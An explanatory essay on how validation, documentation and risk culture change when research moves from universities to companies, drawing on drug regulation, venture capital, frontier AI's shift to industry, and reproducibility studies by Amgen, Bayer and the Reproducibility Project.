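# How Safety Practices Change When AI Research Moves from Universities to Companies

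## What moves from universities to companies, and what counts as safety practice

Technology transfer is the movement of knowledge and inventions from the people who discover them to the people who turn them into products. Much of it is from universities to companies. A university laboratory, often with public funding, discovers a molecule or a method, and a company then spends years and much more money developing it for sale. In the United States, the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 made this easier by letting universities own and license inventions funded by federal grants.

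University scientists build careers by publishing their work, which lets others check it. Companies depend on sales, or the expectation of sales, and may lose both if competitors learn how their products work. But a company that builds on a false result loses its own money, which the scientist who published it usually does not. How moving research to companies affects safety is an old question in medicine and a newer one in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies now build nearly all the leading models.

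### Four routes

The most familiar route is licensing. A university patents a discovery and licenses it to a new company, often one set up by the discoverers, called a spin-out. Google began this way. Two Stanford doctoral students worked out how to rank web pages by the links between them, and Stanford patented the method and licensed it to their company.

Companies can acquire university knowledge without a licence by hiring the researchers who have it. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a talk in which Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester counted 221 AI professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. They also found that AI start-ups founded by graduates of the affected universities raised less early funding afterwards, with the largest drop at the top ten universities. Recruitment can therefore also reduce the supply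 of spin-outs.

Acquisition is the purchase of a small company by a large one, staff and all. Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

Last, research can take place inside a company from the start. The classic case is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bell Labs contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes, but almost always in partnership with universities and at a time when public money funded a wide base of open science around it.

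Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time, came to companies mostly through recruitment and in-house research. Google staff developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Anthropic's founders came from another AI company, OpenAI. Google acquired DeepMind, but DeepMind did most of its best-known work after the sale.

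The route by which research reaches a company determines what the company receives. A licence comes with a patent, some data and a transfer date. A professor who changes jobs brings working habits but few documents. A company that buys another gets its records and unfinished tests, along with staff who may not stay. Research that began in-house has no earlier university version for comparison, so it is hard even to ask whether safety got worse after the move.

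### Validation, documentation and risk culture

"Safety practice" covers several activities that need not rise and fall together.

Validation means checking that a finding is true, or that a product is safe and works, by tests that could fail, so a demonstration that can only succeed does not count. Documentation means the records that let someone else check how a thing was made and tested, whether or not the organisation publishes them. Risk culture means how people in an organisation habitually notice, report and act on danger, whatever the written rules say. It is the hardest of these to observe from outside, and researchers usually have to infer it from surveys, court papers or what staff say after something has gone wrong.

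Careful research can go unpublished, as in this invented example. A university group publishes a paper reporting that a compound shrank tumours in twelve mice. A company licenses the compound and repeats the experiment on sixty mice, without telling its technicians which animals received the drug. The effect is smaller, and the high doses damage the liver. The company records all of this in signed and dated notebooks, drops the compound and publishes nothing.

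Validation and the internal record have plainly improved, but the public record has not. The only paper outsiders can find is still the one about twelve mice, and another laboratory may now waste two years on it. The story gives almost no information about risk culture. Perhaps a junior technician reported the liver damage on the first day and the managers listened, or the managers kept it quiet for months. Anyone who claims that companies are safer or less safe than universities therefore has to specify which practice they mean and, for documentation, who can read the records.

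### The path of a new drug

Much of the best evidence on these practices comes from medicine, because the law specifies when a drug must pass a test. In the discovery stage, scientists look for or create compounds that might become medicines. They then run preclinical tests, in the laboratory and on animals, to establish whether a compound is safe enough to try in people. Most compounds go no further. *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2014) estimates that for each drug that reaches the market, about 5,000 to 10,000 others are dropped.

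Before testing the compound in people, the developer must apply for permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, through an Investigational New Drug application. The application contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, the plan for each study, any earlier results in people and information about the investigators. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for the public, the agency's reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can impose a clinical hold, which stops or delays the trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified, the material for volunteers is misleading, or the application has too little information about the risks. Holds are rare. More often the reviewers send comments, and the developer keeps wide freedom over the trial's design.

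Trials in people then run in three phases, for which the FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, mostly healthy volunteers (patients, for cancer drugs) | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and work out how to design Phase III | About 33% |
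| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find less common side effects | 25–30% |

Together, these shares mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. The developer then applies to the FDA for approval to sell the drug, and studies of several thousand patients may continue after approval.

The amount of evidence needed for drug approval is changing. The FDA's guide asks for two large controlled trials, a standard from the 1960s that Congress loosened in 1997. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that the agency approved from 2016 to 2024, and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies per drug was one. Over the same period, companies sponsored a growing share of the studies, and the National Institutes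 of Health, the main public funder, supported fewer. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in a medical journal that one pivotal trial would generally be enough, as BioPharma Dive reported. It is unclear whether that announcement is official policy. In July the agency's acting head said that certain policies Makary had issued in journals were not official, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. In December, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column in Clinical Supply Leader, still advised companies to plan around one trial.

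These requirements fall on the sponsor, the organisation legally responsible for a trial, and a sponsor may be a company or a university. That creates a trap for anyone comparing the two. Universities tend to do the early work and companies the large trials, so a drug often changes owner at about the time the tests get stricter anyway. Set a university's mouse study beside a company's Phase III trial and the difference between them reflects the stage as much as the owner. (Medical devices follow separate rules, and many reach the market on the strength of their likeness to an older device.)

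### How venture capital pays

Research often passes through a start-up on its way from a university to a large company. A start-up is a young company that lives on investors' money before it has steady income. The money usually comes from venture capital firms, which raise funds from pension schemes, university endowments and similar sources to buy shares in young companies. These firms invest in instalments called rounds. Before each round, they look at what the company has achieved and decide whether to continue.

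Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, show why a project that isn't worth funding all at once can be worth funding in stages. In their example, a project costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing, so it loses $10 on average. Now suppose an early test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 more than it costs. A 10% chance of gaining $890 is worth $89, so the test is worth running at any price below that.

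Venture capital returns are very uneven. Among American start-ups that received their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009, Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and that 6% produced about half of the total gross return. Many failed companies leave no recorded sale price, so the researchers had to assume values for them, but data from eleven venture firms showed a similar pattern. Investors also can't reliably pick the winners in advance. At one large and successful firm, the scores that partners gave to companies when they first invested had a correlation of just 0.1 with the eventual returns. In one well-known success, the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion, 320 times the cost.

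Investors see that return only when they sell. A fund typically lasts about ten years, so each company needs an "exit" within that time, either a stock-market listing or a sale to a larger company. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, report that sales have become much more common than listings, which is one reason acquisition matters so much to the fate of university discoveries. The ten-year limit also draws investors towards ideas whose prospects become clear quickly, such as software. Biotechnology takes longer but still suits them, because they can estimate what a drug will be worth if it passes its trials.

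The early test in the $110 calculation measures whether the project will make money, and the calculation leaves out harm to anyone. For a drug, profit and safety are closely linked, since a company cannot sell what the FDA will not approve. But software can pass every commercial test and still have a fault that nobody has looked for.

Investors can also oversee companies. They often take seats on the board, and board members can ask to see results that no outsider will read. Lerner and Nanda think this oversight has weakened. Competition for promising companies has produced contracts that favour founders, and some newer investors hold stakes in hundreds of firms and have little experience supervising them.

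### The shift in AI

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of notable AI models, chosen by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or heavy citation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 of them for 2025. Companies built 87 (91.6%), universities built one on their own, and companies and universities built five together. The list doesn't include every model, and small university models are less likely to get onto it, but deciding the borderline cases differently would not close a gap of 87 to one.

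Until the early 2000s, universities and companies had fairly even shares of AI research, according to *Study*, Eastwood's MIT Sloan article about a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. By the time of that paper, companies were producing the largest models of any given year 96% of the time. "Research", "largest models" and "notable models" are different measures, so the figures can't be combined into a single trend.

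Universities still write most AI papers, with 68.1% of publications in 2024 against 11.5% from companies, according to Stanford HAI. Even on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products build on, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university. But development of the most capable systems has moved to companies, which disclose less and less about them.

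AI research moved from universities to companies mainly because of cost. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. It cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Public money has not closed the gap with companies. In 2021, American government agencies other than the Defense Department allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, as much as Google alone spent on DeepMind in 2019. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent national AI resource for researchers.

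People and data also moved to companies. Roughly 70% of new AI PhDs were taking jobs in industry by 2023, up from 20% two decades earlier, and the number of research faculty has stayed about flat since 2006 while industry hiring rose eightfold. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that AI researchers in industry published less than academics but received about twice as many citations on average. That could mean that companies make researchers more influential, or just that they hire influential ones. Companies also routinely collect data from their users. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* attributes their data advantage to a "cavalier attitude" to intellectual property that no serious university would allow. If that is right, part of the advantage came from a difference in norms, and universities could not have gained that part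 with more money.

Drug research is also expensive, yet universities and companies share it about evenly. Thompson's explanation, in Eastwood's article, is that drug research can be divided. A university can identify a target in the body at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company. A large AI model can't be divided that way, because anyone who wants to add a new ability has to build on the whole existing model, which a company owns. Drug research therefore has a handover point, marked by a licence and an application to the regulator. Frontier AI mostly had no such point. Researchers changed employers, and the later models never belonged to a university.

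## Four views of what the move does to safety

People who study the move from universities to companies disagree about its effect on safety, and much of the disagreement is about motives. Some think companies drop the checks universities relied on and have no reason to replace them (the erosion view). Others think companies check harder than universities because they bear the consequences of their own mistakes (the discipline view). Still others instead credit the law (the regulation view) or the scientists, who bring their habits when they change jobs (the carried-norms view). Few writers hold any of these views in a pure form. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies how reliable research is, has supplied arguments for both the erosion and discipline views.

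### The erosion view

Reviewers read a university scientist's paper before it is published, and rivals can try to repeat the work afterwards. These checks happen without anyone ordering them, because scientists need to publish. Companies don't need to publish and have good reason to work fast and keep their work secret, so the checks lapse when research moves into a company. If nothing replaces them, mistakes last longer and outsiders cannot find them.

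Ioannidis made this case for medicine in *Stealth research* (2015). His example was Theranos, a private blood-testing company that seven news outlets had covered but that had published almost nothing in peer-reviewed journals. In a passage that The Stanford Daily quotes, he wrote that such secrecy creates "total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". The argument applies even when the technology is good, because outsiders who have press coverage but no data can't tell a brilliant test from a useless one. Ioannidis and colleagues later found the same lack of publication widespread among highly valued health start-ups, as MedCity News (2019) reported, and *‘Stealth’ corporate innovation* (2019) extended the criticism to new drugs.

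Outside auditors might replace peer review. In 2018, for instance, Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial bias in commercial face-recognition systems. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson doubt that academics can keep auditing AI in this way. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* describes companies' hold on the field's resources, which means an academic can examine a leading model only if its owner allows it. A small university model is a poor substitute, because some abilities appear only in very large models and some faults, such as toxic language, get worse with size.

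*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) explains why the owner might refuse. A company that runs an AI product has records of what users typed, how the model replied and what went wrong, and independent researchers have almost none of this. The records would help researchers measure harm, but they could also help a rival or somebody who wants to sue. Strauss and colleagues call the secrecy "an economically rational response" to these risks.

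To see what companies do publish, they sorted 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text and images) that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Their figures give the erosion view mixed support. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, but the university share was only 6%. A larger share of company papers covered safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12%. The count leaves out system cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model to report its tests and risks.

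The gap is clearer on individual subjects. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published eight, although universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. The companies concentrated on how models behave in the laboratory and wrote little about what happens once people use them. This leaves the public record incomplete on products already on sale, which is a narrower problem than a general neglect of safety.

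### The discipline view

In 2008 the venture firm Atlas Venture declined to invest in a start-up with a new approach to some fashionable drug targets. The start-up spent about $5 million trying to confirm the university research it was based on, but never could. People who went back to the original notebooks found that the founder's laboratory had ignored all the negative data. Bruce Booth, a partner at Atlas, told the story in *Academic bias & biotech failures* (2011) on his blog, LifeSciVC.

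Booth thinks outright fraud is rare. He blames competition in academic science, where the winners get the grants and journals mostly print positive findings. A laboratory under that pressure publishes its best experiment instead of its typical one and writes off contradictory data as technical failures. It may also rely on some local condition, such as a particular serum or batch of cells, that nobody elsewhere can reproduce. Levin and Behar-Cohen (2017), in *The Academic-Industrial Complexity*, think industry laboratories cannot reproduce about 80% of academic results. They also say deception is not the cause, and attribute the problem to the way research is done in two "strikingly different enterprises".

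A company has a stronger motive to find errors in a result because its own work starts from that result. *Want Better Data?* (BioWorld, 2012) describes a paper in a leading journal as a happy ending for an academic. For a company scientist, the same paper may be the start of a billion-dollar development effort, which will fail if the finding is false. The article adds that this doesn't make company scientists better people or better scientists.

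Some rough numbers show how strong the motive can be. Companies and investors say that repeating an academic finding takes one to two years and $500,000 to $2 million per project, according to Jasny, Wigginton and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering reproducibility in industry-academia research*. Suppose a company is about to spend $50 million on a drug and will lose all of it if the university's finding is false. If one finding in ten is false, the company loses $5 million on average if it doesn't check, so a $2 million repeat that reliably catches false findings is worth paying for. Booth cites an "unspoken rule" among industry scientists that at least half of published findings don't hold up. On that assumption, the repeat prevents an average loss of at least $25 million.

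The calculation holds only while the company itself would lose the $50 million. It fails for a founder who can sell the company before the trials, and for a product whose faults injure somebody else. It also gets weaker as the company runs out of money. The BioWorld author concedes that selective reporting in industry happens later, in clinical trials, where the published account can leave out whole groups of patients. By then the company has paid for the trial and needs a good result, so it can be less strict about its own findings than about those it buys.

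Booth's story is also less reassuring than he suggests. Atlas did not invest, but someone else put in the $5 million. He advises investors to have an independent laboratory repeat the work before they commit, advice they would not need if they already did so routinely.

### The regulation view

Testing costs a company money, but much of the benefit goes to patients or users who would otherwise be harmed. A company left to itself will therefore stop testing once it has enough evidence to sell the product. People who hold the regulation view conclude that the amount of testing depends on who can block the sale, and that it matters little whether a university or a company does the work.

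Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, has worked out how a regulator's power to refuse a product changes a company's behaviour. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before its next step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Many rules require tests or reports without giving the regulator this veto. Carpenter and Ezell argue that combining required tests with a veto matters because a regulator that can refuse a product can also insist on how the company tests it.

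One effect of the regulator's veto is on individual products. The regulator probably demands more evidence for a launch than the company would demand of itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely than it otherwise would. Most of the cost of regulation comes from these extra tests, and the decision itself costs little.

The other incentive comes from future products. Drug companies earn more from new medicines than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company needs the regulator's approval repeatedly. A good reputation with the agency can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait, which gives a company reason to behave well even with a drug it could afford to lose.

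Regulation also explains why companies keep such careful records. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain that drew on interviews with 20 experts, describes what the FDA expects from the maker of a high-risk medical device that runs on software. The developer has to document its data and algorithms throughout development, agree on its test plan with the agency and report failures to a central registry. Inspectors can examine the company's data, processes and systems at will, and the developer must prove that the product is safe and works. On this account, signed and dated notebooks are a sensible way to prepare for an FDA inspection and have little to do with a company's character.

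If that is right, a company without such a regulator should behave differently, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies do. Drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they can't sell a drug without approval. AI companies mostly face penalties after the event, and the institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the industry, says large firms treat the fines as "a budget line".

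The regulation view is more convincing about required approval than about liability, the threat of being sued. A company that fears a lawsuit may test more, but it may also write less down and publish nothing, since the other side's lawyers can use a record of a known fault. Strauss and colleagues name litigation as one reason why AI companies keep their data private.

Many of the law's standards also came from scientists. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's expectations developed alongside new methods in pharmacology, and that cancer researchers, especially at the government's National Cancer Institute, shaped its idea of testing drugs in phases. Regulators made these practices compulsory after scientists had worked them out, so scientists might keep to some of them even if the law didn't require them.

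### The carried-norms view

On this view, scientists learn in universities to value open publication and the freedom to follow a problem wherever it leads, and they keep these values when they join a company. Companies need and compete for these scientists. If scientists would turn down money rather than give up their standards, a company that wants to hire good ones has to let them work as they were trained to.

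The best evidence that scientists do turn down money comes from the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which examined how pay relates to "science", his term for an employer letting its researchers pursue and publish work of their own choosing. Stern saw two reasons why a company might allow this. Researchers may like it enough to accept lower wages. Or it may be a "ticket of admission" to the scientific community, which lets the company learn early about discoveries elsewhere. A company that profits in that way doesn't need to pay less, and might pay more.

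Comparing different scientists' salaries can't show whether freedom to publish comes with lower pay, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. For example, a strong candidate might be offered $100,000 by a company that allows publishing and $110,000 by one that doesn't, while a weaker candidate is offered $80,000 and $88,000. If the strong candidate chooses freedom and the weaker one chooses money, the scientist who can publish earns $100,000 and the one who can't earns $88,000. Those two salaries suggest that freedom comes with higher pay, even though each candidate's offer from the company that allows publishing was the lower one.

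Stern collected the sets of job offers that postdoctoral biologists received before they accepted one. To hold ability constant, he compared the offers each person had received, a method economists call researcher fixed effects. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower wages. This remained true when Stern left out university jobs, so low university pay doesn't fully explain it. But the pattern does not hold without the comparison within each person.

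The study supports the first step of the carried-norms argument better than the later ones. It measured freedom to choose and publish research, and a scientist can want both very much and still be careless about safety. Also, if scientists will accept less pay in return for being allowed to publish, a company can offer them more pay and forbid it. Norms that scientists will give up for more pay last only while companies would rather honour them than pay the extra.

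Another difficulty is that the people who move to companies may be the ones with the weakest attachment to academic norms. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* (Bikard, Teodoridis and Vakili, 2018) cites several studies in which the scientists with the strongest "taste for science" tended to join universities, while those who cared more about applied work and money went into industry. This objection has less force in AI, where most new PhDs now take industry jobs, so those who go can't be only the least academic.

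### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations in four situations.

| View | A technology licensed from a university | A start-up outside regulation | A company after it is bought | Publishing bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Outside checks weaken once the company takes over | Large claims, little evidence, no way for outsiders to tell | Gets worse, as the new owner cuts work that doesn't pay | Companies publish fewer than universities |
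| Discipline | The company repeats the work and drops what fails | Careful, provided the investors would bear the loss | Steady or better, since the buyer checks before it pays | Results stay private, but the company acts on them |
| Regulation | Testing rises when the law requires it, whoever the owner is | Little beyond what customers ask for, until rules arrive | No change unless different rules now apply | Companies publish where the law compels them and someone enforces it |
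| Carried norms | Depends on whether the discoverers come with the licence | Varies with the founders and early staff | Holds at first, then weakens if staff leave or the owner withdraws support | Continues while researchers control publication |

Licensed drugs are poor evidence for choosing between the discipline and regulation views, since both predict more testing after a company takes over a drug from a university. The useful evidence is the work a company does before any law requires it, such as repeating the university's experiments on a molecule it may never take into human trials.

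Unregulated start-ups make it easier to tell those two views apart, but the erosion and regulation views both imply that such companies will do little testing, and differ only on the remedy. Requiring companies to publish should help if the problem is secrecy. If the problem is that nobody can block the product, publication alone will change little, and a confidential review by a regulator with a veto might do more.

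The sale of a company is the closest thing to a clean test of the carried-norms view, because the owner changes overnight while the law, the technology and most of the staff stay the same for a time. If safety practices declined after key people left, that would support the view, whereas a decline with the same people still in place would suggest that the new owner's priorities were responsible.

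### Where the views part

The erosion view and the discipline view both depend on how reliable university research is. If peer review and repetition don't catch a good share of errors, companies lose little by leaving them behind, and the erosion view is weaker. Ioannidis himself gives reason to doubt that they do. In *How to Make More Published Research True*, he wrote that many published findings are false or exaggerated, and cited an estimate that 85% of research resources are wasted. His two positions are consistent, since a weak check is better than none. But if the check is weak, losing it matters less than the warnings about secrecy suggest. Weak checks also support the discipline view, which depends on university results being unreliable enough to be worth checking.

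Without a law, companies may or may not add their own checks. In their argument, Carpenter and Ezell assume that the regulator's standard is higher than the company's, but say little about how high the company's would be without regulation. The $50 million example suggests that it could be quite high where a false result is expensive and quickly discovered. A company has much less to fear from selling a bad product when customers can't easily tell it from a good one.

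Start-up finance can also affect whether a company drops a weak drug candidate. A large company that drops one can spend the money on another. A start-up with a single candidate has nothing else to spend it on, and for its founders, admitting failure means the end of the company. They may prefer to press on and hope for a buyer. Their investors might stop them, as the discipline view expects, or might share that hope, because a few big successes make up for most of a fund's losses. In that case, venture capital keeps funding weak products that an older company would have abandoned.

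Even if scientists do carry their standards into a company, they don't own it, and its owner can change. Stern's biologists were bargaining when their position was strongest. A scientist with several offers can choose an employer that allows publishing. Three years later, with a new parent company and shares that haven't yet paid out, the same scientist has less bargaining power.

Drugs may be a bad guide to frontier AI on any of these points. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, knows roughly what harms to look for and can see that tests are taking place. They doubt that AI meets these conditions. It is hard to say what counts as the product, nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on the harms, and many organisations may contribute to a single system. The discipline view also has a problem. Trials usually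 expose false claims about a drug, but a false claim that a model is safe might go unnoticed for a long time and bring its maker no penalty.

Frontier AI is no longer outside official control in the United States. In 2026 the government began evaluating new models under an executive order, and OpenAI delayed a version of ChatGPT after a reported request from the White House. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such vetting, argues that this may amount to an "FDA for AI" with standards so obscure that no one knows what would make a model safe enough to release. If that description is fair, AI companies now face something like a veto with no published test to pass. By Carpenter and Ezell's reasoning, this vetting would probably be less effective than the FDA's, because a company can hardly run the tests a regulator wants before it knows what they are.

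## How reliable university research is when a company takes it over

Whether a company improves on a university's practice depends partly on how good the university's work was. Many drug companies have some idea of this because they repeat a published experiment before spending serious money on it, although the law doesn't require it. In 2011 and 2012, the large drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they could not confirm most of the findings they had tried to repeat.

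### Amgen, Bayer and two looser figures

For about ten years, cancer scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm published findings before building on them. Glenn Begley, who had led the work, and Lee Ellis, a cancer surgeon, described it in *Nature* in 2012. Of the 53 papers they classed as "landmark" studies, Amgen had confirmed the findings of six (11%).

Amgen's team had deliberately chosen papers that reported something completely new, so it expected some failures. When a repeat failed, the scientists tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and run the experiment again under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. But Amgen also applied a stricter test than the journals had, checking whether the findings held in additional models. Some of the 47 failures may therefore be real results that hold in only one kind of mouse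 and are no use to a drug company.

In the papers that held up, researchers had paid close attention to controls, materials and their own bias, and had described all their data. In the papers that failed, researchers often knew which samples had received the treatment when they analysed them, and they often showed the result of a single experiment. Some of these failed papers were followed by hundreds of others that built on the finding without testing it. Some also led to clinical trials, in which patients volunteered for treatments that probably could not work.

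Bayer's figure comes from a questionnaire in which 23 heads of laboratories compared published data with Bayer's own findings for 67 early projects from the previous four years, 47 of them on cancer. The two matched completely in only 20–25% of projects. In almost two-thirds, the discrepancies delayed the project or, more often, ended it. A match was no more likely when Bayer copied the published method exactly or when the findings came from prestigious journals. The Bayer scientists stressed that they were not alleging fraud, and acknowledged that other laboratories might fail to reproduce Bayer's own results.

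These are the best company figures, but some of Bayer's cancer papers may also be among Amgen's 53. The figures also may not describe universities alone, since Fox News' *In cancer science, many discoveries don't hold up* says only that "a high proportion" of the unreliable studies came from university laboratories.

Two more figures often appear beside them. Booth's rule that at least half of published findings fail rests on the experience of people who have tried to repeat them. On LifeSciVC, he says dozens of research staff support it, but gives no count of experiments. He made the same complaint a few weeks later in BioCentury's *Hedging against academic risk* (2011), and Bayer's scientists then quoted the rule in support of their own result. Levin and Behar-Cohen say the industry "has long known" their figure of about 80%. It is close to what Bayer and Amgen reported, so it is safer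 to read it as a summary of the same experience than as a third measurement.

### An open attempt

Bayer and Amgen did not publish enough for anyone to check their findings about reproducibility. According to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, neither company disclosed which effects it had studied, how it chose them, its methods or its data. *The Problem of Irreproducible Bioscience Research* (2023) notes the irony that nobody could reproduce these findings. The companies weren't solely to blame. Begley told Reuters that some of the original authors had made Amgen sign agreements not to disclose results that contradicted theirs. In 2016, Alberts and Amgen's Kamb announced a journal channel for both successful and failed replications in *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data*.

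The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did the same kind of work in public. Its organisers chose cancer because of the Bayer and Amgen reports, and planned to repeat findings from 50 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. They later settled on 193 experiments from 53 papers, and had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers when they reported the results in 2021. None of the 193 experiments had enough published detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors did not reply or gave no useful help.

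Of the positive effects that the team tested, 40% passed most of its five statistical criteria for a successful repeat. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original paper. The success rate is much higher than Amgen's 11%, but the project counted individual effects where Amgen counted whole papers, and it did not test whether a finding held in other models. The rate also excludes the 143 experiments that the team never finished. Both the open project and the companies found that most striking results in this field shrink or disappear when somebody else tries to repeat them. The project also measured how poor university documentation can be, which no company had done.

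### How many findings should fail

A high failure rate doesn't require carelessness. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments have 50% power, meaning that they detect a true effect half the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that one false idea in twenty looks true by chance. They will get 50 positive results from the true ideas and 45 from the 900 false ones. Only 50 of the 95 positive findings, or about 53%, are true. As a formula:

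share of positive findings that are true = (power × share of ideas that are true) ÷ (power × share of ideas that are true + false-positive rate × share of ideas that are false)

If a company then repeated all 95 experiments independently, with 80% power and the same 5% false-positive rate, it would confirm 40 of the 50 true findings and about two of the 45 false ones. About 95% of the confirmed findings would be true, compared with about 53% of the original 95.

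The company has also confirmed only 42 of the 95 findings. More than half have failed, as Booth's rule predicts, although everyone in the example was honest and competent. Changing the assumptions brings the figure closer to what the companies saw. In the second row of the table, only one idea in a hundred is true, as might be the case for very surprising claims. In the third, one in ten is still true, but university scientists report a fifth of their negative results as positive, perhaps by showing only the best experiment.

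| Assumptions | Positive findings that are true | Findings the repeat confirms | Confirmed findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ideas true, honest reporting | 53% | 44% | 95% |
| 1% of ideas true, honest reporting | 9% | 12% | 62% |
| 10% of ideas true, a fifth of negative results reported as positive | 22% | 21% | 82% |

The 12% is close to Amgen's result and the 21% to Bayer's, but the inputs are invented, and other combinations would fit as well. A failure rate alone therefore can't show whether university scientists cut corners or tested ideas that were unlikely to be true. Begley and Ellis saw problems such as unblinded analysis and partial data in the failed papers, which suggests that cutting corners explains at least some of the failures.

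The formula leaves out several things that matter to a company. It treats a finding as true or false, when companies are usually disappointed by effects that are real but too small or too narrow to make a drug. It assumes the repeat is independent, but two laboratories that use the same contaminated cells will make the same mistake. It also doesn't account for the harm of losing true findings, and in the example 50 are lost in the original experiments and another ten in the repeat. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks treatments for trials. They accept that it passes many false leads, but say nobody knows how often it rejects real ones. If a missed cure harms patients more than a failed trial does, a stricter test is not always better.

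Bayer found that results reported by several independent groups were no easier to reproduce than results from one. This is probably because groups that fail to confirm a finding tend not to publish, so most of the published results agree. A company therefore can't count on published confirmations, and has to pay for a repeat of the experiment so that it sees the result whether or not the finding is confirmed.

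### Investors who pay for the repeat

In 2011, Booth advised investors to wait until more laboratories had published the same result, but Bayer's evidence suggests this advice was weak. He also recommended an independent repeat, and suggested first signing an option agreement, which reserves the right to license a discovery. He wanted university technology-transfer offices to spend their seed funds on such repeats instead of on founding companies, which would have moved the check to before a company took over the research.

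Atlas now does much of this replication itself. In LifeSciVC's *Twenty Years In Early Stage Biotech VC (Part 1)* (2025), Booth writes that repeating the academic finding is a primary goal of the small first (seed) investment in many of the firm's new start-ups. Sometimes the firm does it before investing. He says he has "killed" a number of seed-stage companies because they could not reproduce the discovery they were founded on. Closing a company at that stage is cheap, but investors may be less willing to do so once it has spent tens of millions.

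This is one firm's account of itself, and Booth gives no figures. But together with the work at Amgen and Bayer, it is good evidence for the discipline view, because the companies ran these checks long before any regulator asked for data. The benefit of the checks mostly stays inside the company.

### The race to publish

Universities train scientists to be careful but reward them for being first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how competition to be first affects the quality of research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits the question because scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data.

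Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein, and used features such as the protein's type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They called this its potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

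Adjusting for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. The gap also appeared among structures from the same laboratory head. A better check compared other scientists with publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published a paper on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for everyone else. The two sets of scientists did work of about the same quality on low-potential structures, but as potential rose, quality fell much more steeply among the scientists competing for credit. Hill and Stein attribute a gap of at least 0.4 standard deviations to competition. In their survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

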